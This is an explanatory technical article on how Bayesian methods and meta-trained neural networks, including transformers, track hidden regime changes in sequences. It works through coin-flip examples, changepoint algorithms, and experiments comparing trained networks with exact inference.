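# Belief updating and regime change in sequence models and agents

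## What are beliefs and regime changes in a sequence model?

A sequence model is a program that takes a string of symbols, such as words, musical notes or coin flips, and returns a probability for each symbol that could come next. Large language models, which power chatbots, are sequence models whose symbols (tokens) are words or pieces of words. Predicting the next symbol from the earlier ones works well as long as the process that generates the data follows the same rules, but those rules often change. A *regime* is a stretch of the sequence in which the rules and their parameters stay fixed. A *change point* is the moment when one regime gives way to the next, and the *hazard rate* is the probability, at each step, that the regime changes. With a hazard rate of 0.01, regimes last 100 steps on average.

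The usual score for such a model is log loss. If the model gave probability p to the symbol that then arrived, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 1 bit when p is one half, and 2 bits when p is a quarter, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, but even then it is rarely zero. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a predictor that uses the true probabilities has an average loss of 0.72 bits per flip, while one that always gives heads a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the second predictor's *regret* relative to the first.

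### Networks, and two places where learning happens

A recurrent network keeps a vector of fixed size. When a symbol arrives, the network computes a new vector from the old one and the symbol, so anything it retains about the past must fit in that vector.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works differently. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. Each position's vector is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026), which researchers call the *residual stream*. The model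 computes next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector at the last position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that attention can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces a transformer to compress the past into a compact summary.

A network can learn through changes in its weights or its activations. Its *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In pretraining, a program feeds the network the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. Its *activations* are the temporary values it computes while processing an input. If a prompt contains many coin flips that are mostly heads, a language model may assign heads a higher probability even though its weights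 haven't changed. This is *in-context learning*, and in a standard transformer its effects disappear when a new conversation starts. *Meta-training* combines both kinds of learning. Engineers train one network on many sampled tasks, such as predicting flips of thousands of coins with different biases, so that its weights come to hold a procedure for adapting to whichever coin it is given.

Most older engineering work on changing data, known as work on *concept drift*, adapts models by updating their weights. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which a classifier makes predictions, a detector tracks a measure such as the classifier's error rate, and the classifier retrains on a window of recent data when that measure crosses a threshold. A language model doesn't retrain partway through a prompt, so any adaptation to a change there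 happens in its activations.

### A coin example

A magician owns two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time, and coin B 20%. She secretly picks one, with equal probability, and starts flipping it.

The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any data: one half for A, one half for B. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. For a single head it is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which yields the *posterior*:

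P(A | heads) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The *predictive distribution* for the next flip is the average of the two coins' distributions, weighted by each coin's posterior probability. The probability of heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*. Using only the likelier coin would give 0.8.

Every further head multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and every tail divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. The order of the flips makes no difference, and data with this property are called *exchangeable*.

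Now suppose that heads lead by ten, which puts the odds at about a million to one for A, and the magician secretly swaps to coin B. A predictor that assumes one coin throughout still gives heads a probability of almost 0.8. Its average loss is about 1.9 bits per flip at first, compared with 0.72 for someone who knew of the swap. The odds are even again only once tails have outnumbered heads by ten since the swap, which takes about 17 flips at coin B's rate. A predictor that had discarded everything before the swap would favour B by four to one after a single tail.

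The problem comes from leaving the swap out of the list of hypotheses, not from Bayes' rule. Once the list includes a hazard rate, the coin in use becomes an unseen state that changes at random with fixed probabilities and produces the flips, so the set-up is a *hidden Markov model*. The flips are no longer exchangeable, because a recent tail is stronger evidence about the current coin than an old one, and the exact calculation (known as filtering) automatically gives old evidence less weight.

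### Belief states

In the magician's case, one number, the current probability that coin A is in use, sums up a run of flips of any length. Such a summary is a *belief state*. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a vector from which some function, with no other access to the past, could generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. Statisticians call it a *sufficient statistic* of the past for predicting the future. For a hidden Markov model with known parameters, the posterior over the hidden states meets the definition.

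The definition covers the whole future, not just the next symbol. An example from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. A source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows this rule starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. We can compare three pasts the observer might have seen.

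| Symbols so far | Belief about the next step of the cycle | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all three steps equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | certainly the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | the 0 or the 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the symbol after it, so scoring only the next-symbol forecast would not distinguish them.

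*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi) states that a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the entire future if it is sufficient for predicting the next symbol and its next value depends only on its present value and the new symbol. A recurrent network updates its vector this way, so if it predicts perfectly at every step, it must carry a belief state. A transformer's final vector need not update this way, so the result does not guarantee that it carries one.

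Here, a "belief" is a probability distribution over hidden states or parameters, and the term does not imply consciousness. Chalmers (2025) defends this kind of usage in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and that belief-like states can be defined broadly enough to cover such cases without settling whether the system has a mind.

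### Three kinds of change

A source can change in ways other than a swap between two familiar coins. The kind of change determines which old evidence a predictor should keep.

In an *abrupt change to a new regime*, the old rules stop at one step and unfamiliar ones begin. The magician pockets her coin and takes out one that nobody has seen. The earlier flips carry no information about the new coin's bias, so the predictor should *forget* them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) gives the example of Kate, a newspaper reader who is suddenly interested in New Zealand meat prices because she has to write an article about them.

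Regime changes are hard to tell from chance. Coin A produces a tail one time in five even when nothing has changed, so a predictor that reset its memory at every tail would never learn much. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new pattern has to last for some time before a detector can tell it from noise, so every detector trades speed against false alarms.

In a *return to an old regime*, the magician goes back to a coin she used earlier. Similarly, Kate looks up racing drivers' biographies in the days after a Formula 1 race, at no fixed hour, and her choice of drivers depends on who won. The predictor should *recall* what it learned about the old regime. With two known coins, a couple of flips provide much of the evidence needed to tell which one is back, whereas estimating an unfamiliar bias of 80% to within four percentage points (one standard error) takes about 100 flips. A predictor that deleted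 its old data has to repeat that estimation at every return.

Under *gradual drift*, the coin slowly wears down and its bias changes a little at a time. The older a flip is, the more out of date it is, so the predictor should *discount* flips by age. If each flip counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 10, so the estimate uses about ten flips' worth of data however long the record is. Milder discounting gives a steadier estimate that lags further behind the coin.

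The terms vary between authors. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) and Khan and Sadaoui both call a slow movement of the parameters "incremental" drift and reserve "gradual" for a transition in which the old and new sources are both active and the new one takes over step by step.

A remedy for one kind of change can also interfere with a remedy for another. Žliobaitė reports that designers generally prefer a window of recent data for sudden changes. For recurring regimes, they prefer to select individual examples from anywhere in the record, but a short window would have discarded the older ones. No setting is best for all kinds of change, so a designer has to assume something beforehand about the kind of change. A transformer can use old symbols for as long as they fit in its input, and forgetting, recalling and discounting them are all changes in how much they influence the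 computation.

### Three claims about belief

Suppose a transformer trained on the magician's flips recovers quickly after each swap. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

The first claim is that *the predictions match those of a Bayesian*, meaning that the network's probabilities equal, or nearly equal, those from exact inference with the correct prior and hazard rate. Testing this claim requires only the network's outputs.

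The second is that *the belief is decodable*. To test this, a researcher records the activations, computes the exact posterior for each input, and fits a *probe*, a simple and usually linear map from activations to posteriors. The belief is decodable if the probe recovers the posterior on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

The third is that *the belief is causally used*. To test this, the researcher changes the belief inside the network without changing the input. If the edit moves the probability that coin A is used for the next flip from 0.8 to 0.2, the network's probability for heads should fall from 0.68 to 0.32, as the theory predicts.

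A network can make the best possible predictions without holding a decodable belief, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Hu and colleagues prove this with a source that emits either ACA or BCB, with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so after the first letter a network can pass the same vector to its output layer whether that letter was A or B. It can then predict the third letter by reading the first from its input. Such a network has a loss of 1 bit on the first letter and zero after that, which is the best possible score, but its vector after the first letter contains no information about how the sequence will end. Shai and colleagues cite another case, a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly solves a task in which every third bit depends on the two before it, but does not represent the belief states linearly.

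The gap is wider still for pretrained language models, because their predictions match the ideal only approximately. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that these models approach Bayes-optimal prediction on sequences generated by hidden Markov models as the prompt grows. Some of the methods that came close to the language models' behaviour only fit a map from the last few symbols to the next one, without computing a posterior over hidden states.

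A probe can also decode a belief that the network doesn't use. The probe is a second model, and its success shows that a simple readout can recover the information. The network itself may never recover it, or may rely on something that correlates with the belief, such as a count of recent heads. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports that some quantities in an arithmetic task were already substantially decodable from a transformer at initialisation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could read the depth of nesting, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points.

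For reasons like these, Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their four conditions for calling a representation belief-like. The other three are accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. An edit that fails to change the output also does not settle whether the network uses a belief. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that a probe can read a belief accurately along directions that the network barely uses, while another direction in the same activations controls the output.

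## What does Bayesian inference do when the source changes?

A researcher needs the exact posterior to test whether a network updates like a Bayesian. How to compute it depends on what can follow a change. The magician's case is the easiest because there are only a few regimes, their parameters are known, and the source can return to earlier ones.

### Regimes that return

Let b(i) be the current belief in regime i, and T(i | j) the probability that a source in regime j will be in regime i at the next time step. When a symbol x arrives, the filter updates its belief in two steps.

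1. Apply the transition probabilities: b′(i) = Σⱼ T(i | j) b(j).
2. Multiply by the likelihood and normalise: b(i) = P(x | i) b′(i) / Σₖ P(x | k) b′(k).

The first step allows for a change since the last symbol, and the second applies Bayes' rule. The denominator in the second step is the filter's predicted probability of x, so the same calculation gives the predictive distribution. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2016) gives the update in this form for any number N of regimes. The update takes about N² multiplications per symbol and stores N numbers, regardless of sequence length.

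In this example, the magician's coins are regimes A and B, which emit 1 (heads) with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the hazard rate is 0.05. If b is the belief in A, step 1 becomes b′ = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.9b. Starting from b = 0.5, five 1s in a row raise b to 0.982. Further 1s never raise it past 0.983, because at that level step 1 lowers it to 0.935 and the next 1 raises it back to 0.983.

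When a 0 arrives next, step 2 gives 0.2 × 0.9345 / (0.2 × 0.9345 + 0.8 × 0.0655) = 0.781. Two more 0s lower this probability further.

| Symbols seen | Belief in A | Belief in A for the next symbol | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a long run of 1s | 0.983 | 0.935 | 0.761 |
| then one 0 | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.652 |
| then a second 0 | 0.432 | 0.439 | 0.464 |
| then a third 0 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.318 |

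An observer who starts from even odds and assumes no change needs twenty 0s to cancel twenty 1s. The filter's estimate falls below one half after two 0s, whether they follow twenty 1s or twenty thousand.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic Models of Evidence Accumulation in Changing Environments*, give the update for the odds R in favour of A. With equal switching rates h, it is

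R_new = L × [(1 − h)R + h] / [hR + (1 − h)]

where L is the likelihood ratio of the new symbol (here 4 for a 1 and ¼ for a 0). Setting h to zero leaves R_new = L × R, which is the rule for a source that never changes. With h above zero, the fraction can't exceed (1 − h)/h, which is 19 in the example. Even an observer who was certain of A a moment ago has to leave a 5% chance that the source has just switched.

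The rate of this forgetting depends on the current odds. Step 1 changes almost nothing when the odds are near even, but it removes most of the accumulated evidence when they are extreme. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues compare the exact filter with a simpler one whose log-odds decay at a constant proportional rate. They tune the simpler filter to match the exact one near its resting points. As the information available per regime grows, the exact filter's accuracy approaches 100%, but the simpler one's levels off at about 84%.

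### Regimes never seen before

If the magician can bring out a coin nobody has seen, a list of known regimes doesn't help. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead assume that each regime's parameters are drawn afresh from one prior, independently of everything earlier. Then only the data since the last change help predict the next symbol, and the unknown quantity is how long ago that change happened, which they call the *run length*.

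The algorithm keeps a weight W(r) for each possible run length r, equal to the joint probability of that run length and all the data so far. Let π(r) be the probability that a predictor trained only on the last r symbols gives to the new symbol, and let H be the hazard rate. Each existing hypothesis then either grows by one or contributes to a reset:

- Growth: W_new(r + 1) = W(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)
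- Reset: W_new(0) = Σᵣ W(r) × π(r) × H

Dividing the weights by their sum gives the posterior over run lengths. The forecast for the next symbol is the average of the predictors' forecasts, weighted by these posterior probabilities. H can vary with the age of the run, but it is constant when regime lengths follow a geometric distribution.

The reset term scores the new symbol under the old run, so the new regime starts with the symbol after it. With a constant hazard rate H, a run length of zero therefore has posterior probability H whatever the data. Evidence for a change first appears one symbol later.

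For binary data, a standard choice of predictor within a regime is the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. After n symbols, b of them 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of

(b + ½) / (n + 1).

This is exact Bayesian prediction for a coin of unknown bias, with a prior that somewhat favours biases near 0 and 1. A single 1 raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75, and ten 1s raise it to 0.955. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) restates a known guarantee that this predictor's total loss over n symbols exceeds that of the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight, by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, which is 4.3 bits for 100 symbols.

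Suppose an observer is sure that the last ten symbols, all 1s, came from one regime, and the hazard rate is 0.05. The next symbol is a 0, which has a probability of 0.045 if the old regime continues and 0.5 if a new one has begun. The weights are 0.95 × 0.045 = 0.043 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the probability that a new regime has begun rises from 0.05 to 0.37. An eleventh 1 would have lowered it to 0.027.

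The list of run lengths gains one entry at every step, so the work per symbol grows in proportion to the data seen, and the total work for n symbols grows as n². Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the distribution when its total probability falls below some threshold, such as 10⁻⁴. The average work per symbol is then of the order of the expected run length, although the worst case does not improve. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu worked out this kind of inference independently in the same year as Adams and MacKay.

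Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic-response measurements taken while a well was drilled. The average measurement jumps when the drill enters a new layer of rock, and the inferred run length dropped to zero at points that matched these jumps. The forecasts also became less certain right after each jump, as they should when most of the earlier data no longer applies.

The independence assumption makes the method a poor fit for regimes that return. Radillo and colleagues point out that with two regimes, if you know which one has ended, you know which one has begun. In the earlier example, when regime A has just ended, the probability of a 1 is 0.2, but a run-length predictor goes back to 0.5.

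### Averaging over segmentations

The same problem also arose in data compression. A *segmentation* cuts the sequence into stretches. For each segmentation, we can run a fresh KT estimator on each stretch and multiply the resulting probabilities. The Bayesian forecast is an average over segmentations, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted the data so far. But n symbols have 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, about 10³⁰ for only 100 symbols, which is too many to enumerate.

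Partition Tree Weighting, the method of Veness and colleagues, makes the sum manageable by restricting where cuts can fall. Its prior works like repeated coin-tossing. With probability one half, the whole sequence is a single segment. Otherwise there is a cut at the midpoint, and each half goes through the same procedure. If ρ is the probability that the KT estimator (or another base model) gives to a stretch of data, then

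PTW(whole) = ½ ρ(whole) + ½ PTW(first half) × PTW(second half).

The KT estimator gives the uncut string 1, 1, 0, 0 a probability of 3/128. It gives each half 3/8. Each half could also be cut into single symbols, which gives it a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, and averaging the two gives 5/16 per half. Averaging the uncut and cut cases for the whole string gives ½ × 3/128 + ½ × (5/16)² = 31/512. The uncut case contributes 6/31 of this total, so the probability that nothing changed falls from 0.5 to 0.19 after four symbols.

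This prior allows only five of the eight segmentations of four symbols. If the source changes only after the first symbol, the segmentation must also include an unnecessary cut at the midpoint. Veness and colleagues prove that the method can reproduce any segmentation by adding cuts, with at most about log₂ n + 1 times as many segments. This restriction lets the method run in time proportional to n log n, with memory proportional to log n. With KT as the base predictor, the method's regret relative to a predictor that knows every change point and bias grows at most as the number of regimes times (log n)².

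An earlier method by Willems (1996) averages over every segmentation. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, describe a version that takes time proportional to n² and memory proportional to n. In its prior, a segment that has lasted m symbols ends with probability 1/(2m). Half of all segments end after one symbol, but about 6% outlast 100 symbols, and the average length is infinite. Because the chance of a change depends only on the segment's age, the method computes the same sum as the run-length recursion with H = 1/(2m).

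Under Partition Tree Weighting's prior, a change falls at the exact midpoint half the time, and Genewein and colleagues calculate an average of four changes in 256 symbols. Willems's prior has no special positions, and a change becomes less likely the longer the current regime has lasted. In experiments on synthetic binary data, Veness and colleagues found that Partition Tree Weighting had noticeably lower regret than its competitors when there were few segments, but a slower method that covers more segmentations did slightly better when there were many.

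### Cheaper approximations

Exact methods for unfamiliar regimes need more memory as the data accumulate. The simplest way to avoid this is *exponential forgetting*, which discounts data by age and suits gradual drift. It needs no hypotheses about change points, and for binary data it needs only two counters, which shrink by a constant factor before each new symbol.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and KT's half-counts, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.955 after a long run of 1s, and three 0s only lower it to 0.71. With a factor of 0.5, three 0s lower it from 0.83 to 0.25. But in a stable regime with 80% 1s, the weighted frequency of 1s fluctuates more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.09 for a factor of 0.9. Li, Boyd and colleagues, in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, criticize such schemes in general because their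 fixed parameters encode assumptions about how often and how strongly the source changes.

Still, forgetting sometimes does little harm. Veness and colleagues tested KT, KT with decaying counts, and Partition Tree Weighting in turn as a component of a larger compressor, using a standard collection of files. On a file of geophysical data, the three versions needed 4.38, 4.30 and 4.20 bits per byte respectively. On a book, they were within 0.01 bits per byte of each other.

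A *sliding window* gives full weight to the last w symbols and none to the rest. In the two-regime example, an observer who assumes no change within a window of twenty needs ten 0s after a run of 1s to get back to even odds. With a window of four, the observer needs only two, about as many as the exact filter needs. But the shorter window causes false alarms. Even if regime A never ends, about 18% of windows of four contain at least two 0s.

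A better approximation would forget quickly only when there is reason to. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, prove that exact inference already does this when each new regime is an independent draw from the prior. They define the *Bayes factor surprise* of a symbol x as

S = P(x | original prior) / P(x | current belief).

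With hazard rate h and m = h/(1 − h), the exact update is then a mixture of two simpler ones:

new belief = (1 − γ) × (current belief updated on x) + γ × (original prior updated on x), where γ = mS/(1 + mS).

The weight γ is the posterior probability that the regime changed just before x. In the example with ten 1s followed by a 0, S is 0.5/0.045 ≈ 11 and m is 1/19, so γ is 0.37, the same as before.

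Bayes factor surprise differs from Shannon surprise, −log P(x), which is large for any improbable symbol. A symbol that is equally rare under the current belief and the prior has a Bayes factor surprise of 1, so it is no evidence of a change and γ stays at the hazard rate.

The exact mixture keeps gaining components, so Liakoni and colleagues derive three approximations with bounded memory. One keeps a fixed number of run lengths, and another keeps a fixed number of randomly sampled histories. The third averages the logarithms of the two beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. For coin flips, this means multiplying the old counts by 1 − γ before adding the new one, which is exponential forgetting with a variable rate. After ten 1s, a surprising 0 reduces their count to the equivalent of 6.3, while another 1 would reduce it only to 9.7. In their simulations, the three methods did about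 as well as algorithms that need more computation, but for the log-averaging rule, simulations are the only evidence that the result stays close to the exact posterior.

Li and colleagues use partial forgetting. When their method infers a change, it keeps the mean of its belief about the parameters but widens the variance, so some of what it learned carries over. The method must also track which steps had changes, and the number of possible histories doubles with every batch of data. A greedy version keeps only the more likely option at each step. It tends to miss changes when each batch carries only weak evidence, because it can't accumulate that evidence over several steps. Keeping a few of the most likely histories fixes this, because a later batch can reverse an earlier decision.

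### When the hazard rate is unknown

So far the observer has known the hazard rate. A moderate error in this rate often does less harm than one might expect. In the two-regime example, if the observer assumes a rate of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the odds for A climb to about 3,000 to one, and the observer then needs five 0s rather than two to favour B. If it assumes 0.3, its belief in A levels off at 0.88, and a single 0 drops it to 0.32. Since A emits a 0 one time in five, this observer often switches to B while A is still the source.

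Radillo and colleagues simulated observers who assumed the wrong rate of regime change, using noisier data with a true rate of 0.05. An observer who assumed a rate of 0.03 identified the current regime almost as often as one who knew the true rate.

The observer can also infer the rate of change. If the changes were visible, it could estimate the rate by counting them. With a uniform prior on the rate, *a* changes in *n* symbols give an estimate of (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so five changes in 100 symbols give 0.059. Because the changes are hidden, Radillo and colleagues' observer keeps a joint posterior over the current regime and the number of changes so far. It updates this posterior with the same two-step filter, except that step 1 uses a separate rate estimate for each possible count.

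With two regimes and equal switching rates, the observer must track about 2n hypotheses after n symbols. An earlier algorithm by Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) handles unfamiliar regimes by tracking both the change count and the run length, which takes on the order of n² hypotheses. The two-regime approach also needs on the order of n² if the regimes switch at different rates. In the simulations, observers who had to learn the rate started out behind those who knew it and slowly caught up. Learning the rate helps most when the data are moderately noisy. The rate hardly matters if a single symbol nearly identifies the active regime, and the observer can't learn much about it if the symbols carry very little information.

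### Which choices separate the methods

These methods come from neuroscience, statistics, compression and machine learning, and their notations hide how much they share. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *BONE*, propose a common description, whose name is short for Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments. A method has to make three modelling choices:

- a model of the observations within a regime, such as a coin with some bias or a neural network;
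- an *auxiliary variable* that carries information about the current regime, such as the run length;
- a *conditional prior*, which states what to believe about the parameters before the next observation, given the auxiliary variable and the past data.

Two algorithmic choices follow: how to compute the belief about the parameters for each value of the auxiliary variable, and how to weight those values. The weights can be exact posterior probabilities, but many methods use ad hoc rules. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) restates the framework as "generalised Bayesian".

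Most of the differences between the methods in this section come down to the second and third modelling choices.

| Method | Auxiliary variable | Belief about parameters before the next observation | Hypotheses after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known regimes | which of K regimes is active | each regime keeps its own parameters | K |
| Adams and MacKay | run length | unchanged, or back to the original prior | about t |
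| Li and colleagues | which steps had a change | unchanged, or wider around the same mean | 2ᵗ, cut to a fixed number |
| Exponential forgetting | none | moves a little towards the original prior at every step | 1 |

The conditional prior determines whether a method forgets, recalls or discounts the past. A full reset makes the method forget, and adding a little uncertainty at every step makes it discount. A method can recall a regime whose parameters it had to learn only if its auxiliary variable can mark scattered parts of the past as relevant again. A run length can't do this because it selects only the most recent block. Duran-Martin and colleagues also use the description to identify a missing kind of method and supply it, aiming to handle both gradual and sudden change. Their method blends the current belief with the prior while the run seems intact, and resets fully once the run's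 posterior weight falls below a threshold.

### Optimal for an assumed prior

Exact inference has the lowest expected log loss of any predictor if the data come from the assumed prior, meaning that change points and parameters are drawn from it first and the symbols are then drawn given them. Genewein and colleagues give a short proof. Any other predictor's expected loss is higher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictors' distributions over sequences, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because this result concerns the average over the prior, exact inference may not give the best forecast on a particular sequence, or on sequences from a source that changes in some other way.

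A wrong prior adds a bounded amount of loss, as long as it doesn't rule out the true segmentation. If it gives that segmentation probability w, the total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of the same base model told where the changes are. For 1,000 symbols with no changes, the bound is 74 bits with a constant hazard rate of 0.05, about 6 bits with Willems's prior, and 1 bit with Partition Tree Weighting. If the source changes every 20 symbols instead, the constant rate has a smaller bound than Willems's prior, 282 bits against 409. If an observer rules out change and one occurs, w is 0 and there is no bound.

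Inferring the hazard rate reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The observer still needs a prior over rates and assumes one rate holds throughout, which would be wrong for a source that goes a thousand symbols without switching and then switches every ten. Genewein and colleagues tested Willems's method on data drawn from the prior behind Partition Tree Weighting. It performed well, but measurably worse than Partition Tree Weighting itself, which was built for those data. They also trained neural networks to match both methods.

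This makes it hard to call a predictor irrational from its forecasts alone. A predictor that abandons regime A after a single 0 is overreacting if the hazard rate is 0.05, but it is following Bayes' rule if it assumes a rate of 0.3.

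## Do networks trained on changing data learn to predict like Bayesians?

Each exact method above depends on an algorithm designed for one kind of source, whereas meta-training needs only sample sequences. There is a short argument for why a network trained this way should come close to exact inference, and Genewein and colleagues tested this prediction on sequences with hidden change points.

### Why training favours the Bayesian answer

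In meta-training, a program repeatedly samples a task (here, a set of change points and a bias for each regime), generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss on that sequence. The network receives only the symbols in the sequence.

If ψ(τ) is the probability of sampling task τ, and τ(x) is the probability that this task produces the sequence x, then x turns up in training with probability

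ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x), summed over all tasks τ.

This is a Bayesian mixture, and its prior is whatever sampling procedure the engineers chose. As noted earlier, any predictor ρ other than the mixture has a higher expected loss. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

E[log₂ ξ(x) − log₂ ρ(x)] = KL(ξ ‖ ρ).

So exactly one predictor minimises the expected training loss, and it is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the engineers' prior.

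The training procedure doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but a network can still learn Bayesian predictions by matching the frequencies in its training data, as the magician's coins show. Suppose each training sequence comes entirely from coin A or entirely from coin B, with equal probability. Half of the sequences start with heads, and 34% start with two heads (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04). So 68% of the sequences that start with heads have heads again on the second flip, which is the figure Bayes' rule gave earlier. A network that reproduces these frequencies has to output 0.68 after one head, whether or not it computes a posterior.

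A trained network matches the best predictor, the mixture, only if some setting of its weights produces the same predictions (*realisability*) and training finds that setting (*convergence*). For regression with an unknown change point, *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian average.

Either condition can fail in practice. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 16 labels. Each label stood for a pair of symbols, one from each of two independent random processes, and the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had a regret of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two runs, relative to a predictor with the true parameters. An exact Bayesian predictor that didn't use the pairs did slightly better, at 0.124. Eight-layer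 transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the 0.038 of the exact predictor that uses the pairs. Size and training changed together, so we can't tell which condition the smaller models failed to meet.

### Why the model needs memory

Genewein and colleagues call a model *memoryless* if its forecast for each position does not depend on the symbols before it. Such a model fails the realisability condition however large it is.

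By the thousandth flip of an unknown coin, the Bayesian forecast for heads is almost exactly 0.8 if the coin is A and almost exactly 0.2 if it is B. A memoryless model must give the same forecast for that flip whichever coin it is. Its best choice is 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per flip, compared with 0.72 for the Bayesian forecast.

The general proof has the same form. Solomonoff proved that the mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true source, whichever source in the mixture that is. A memoryless model that converged to the mixture would therefore have to converge to two different sources at once. The argument holds for any number of parameters, so a bigger model doesn't help. It also applies to models that use only the last k symbols, for any fixed k, although a longer window should allow a closer approximation.

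### The founding experiment

None of this guarantees that ordinary networks and ordinary training get close to the optimum when the change points are hidden. Genewein and colleagues tested this on binary sequences of 256 symbols. They drew the bias of each regime from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, the KT estimator's prior.

They trained five kinds of network: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that regulate its memory), a version of each with an added stack for storage, and a transformer. They trained each from ten random initialisations and measured total regret on 10,000 test sequences, relative to a predictor given the true bias at every step. For comparison, they ran Partition Tree Weighting, Willems's method, and a "KT Oracle", which is given the change points and restarts its counts at each one.

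The experiment used four distributions of change points. These are the results when the training and test data came from the same one:

| Change points | Most relevant reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes of one fixed length | KT Oracle | All kinds of network quite reliably reached the oracle's level |
| Regime lengths uniform from 1 to 256 | Willems's method (not exact here) | The networks beat it |
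| Partition Tree Weighting's prior | Partition Tree Weighting (exact) | The best runs were near-optimal, except that the plain recurrent network did slightly worse |
| Willems's prior | Willems's method (exact) | Every network matched it almost exactly, in every run |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because the networks had to infer hidden changes and were compared with the true optimum. The fixed-length row is much weaker evidence of inference. If every regime lasts 20 symbols, a network can match the oracle by counting to 20, without detecting any change from the data.

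When regime lengths were drawn uniformly, Genewein and colleagues had no exact algorithm to compare with, so the networks' better performance than Willems's method shows only that they had learned something about the true lengths. Adams and MacKay's run-length recursion, with a hazard rate that rises with the age of the regime, would be exact here and would make a more stringent test.

The recurrent networks could not have stored the sequence in their stacks, because the best stack had only eight cells of eight numbers each. The transformer has every earlier symbol available, and it did best with its full input.

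### What happens outside the training distribution

The networks also made the mistakes one would expect from their training prior. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on Willems's prior and tested them on regimes of uniform length. The networks' regret closely matched that of Willems's method on the same data. Networks trained on Partition Tree Weighting's prior did slightly better than Partition Tree Weighting itself in this test. Those that had fitted the method more closely in training were less robust to the shift, which suggests that approximating a prior poorly can help when the prior is wrong.

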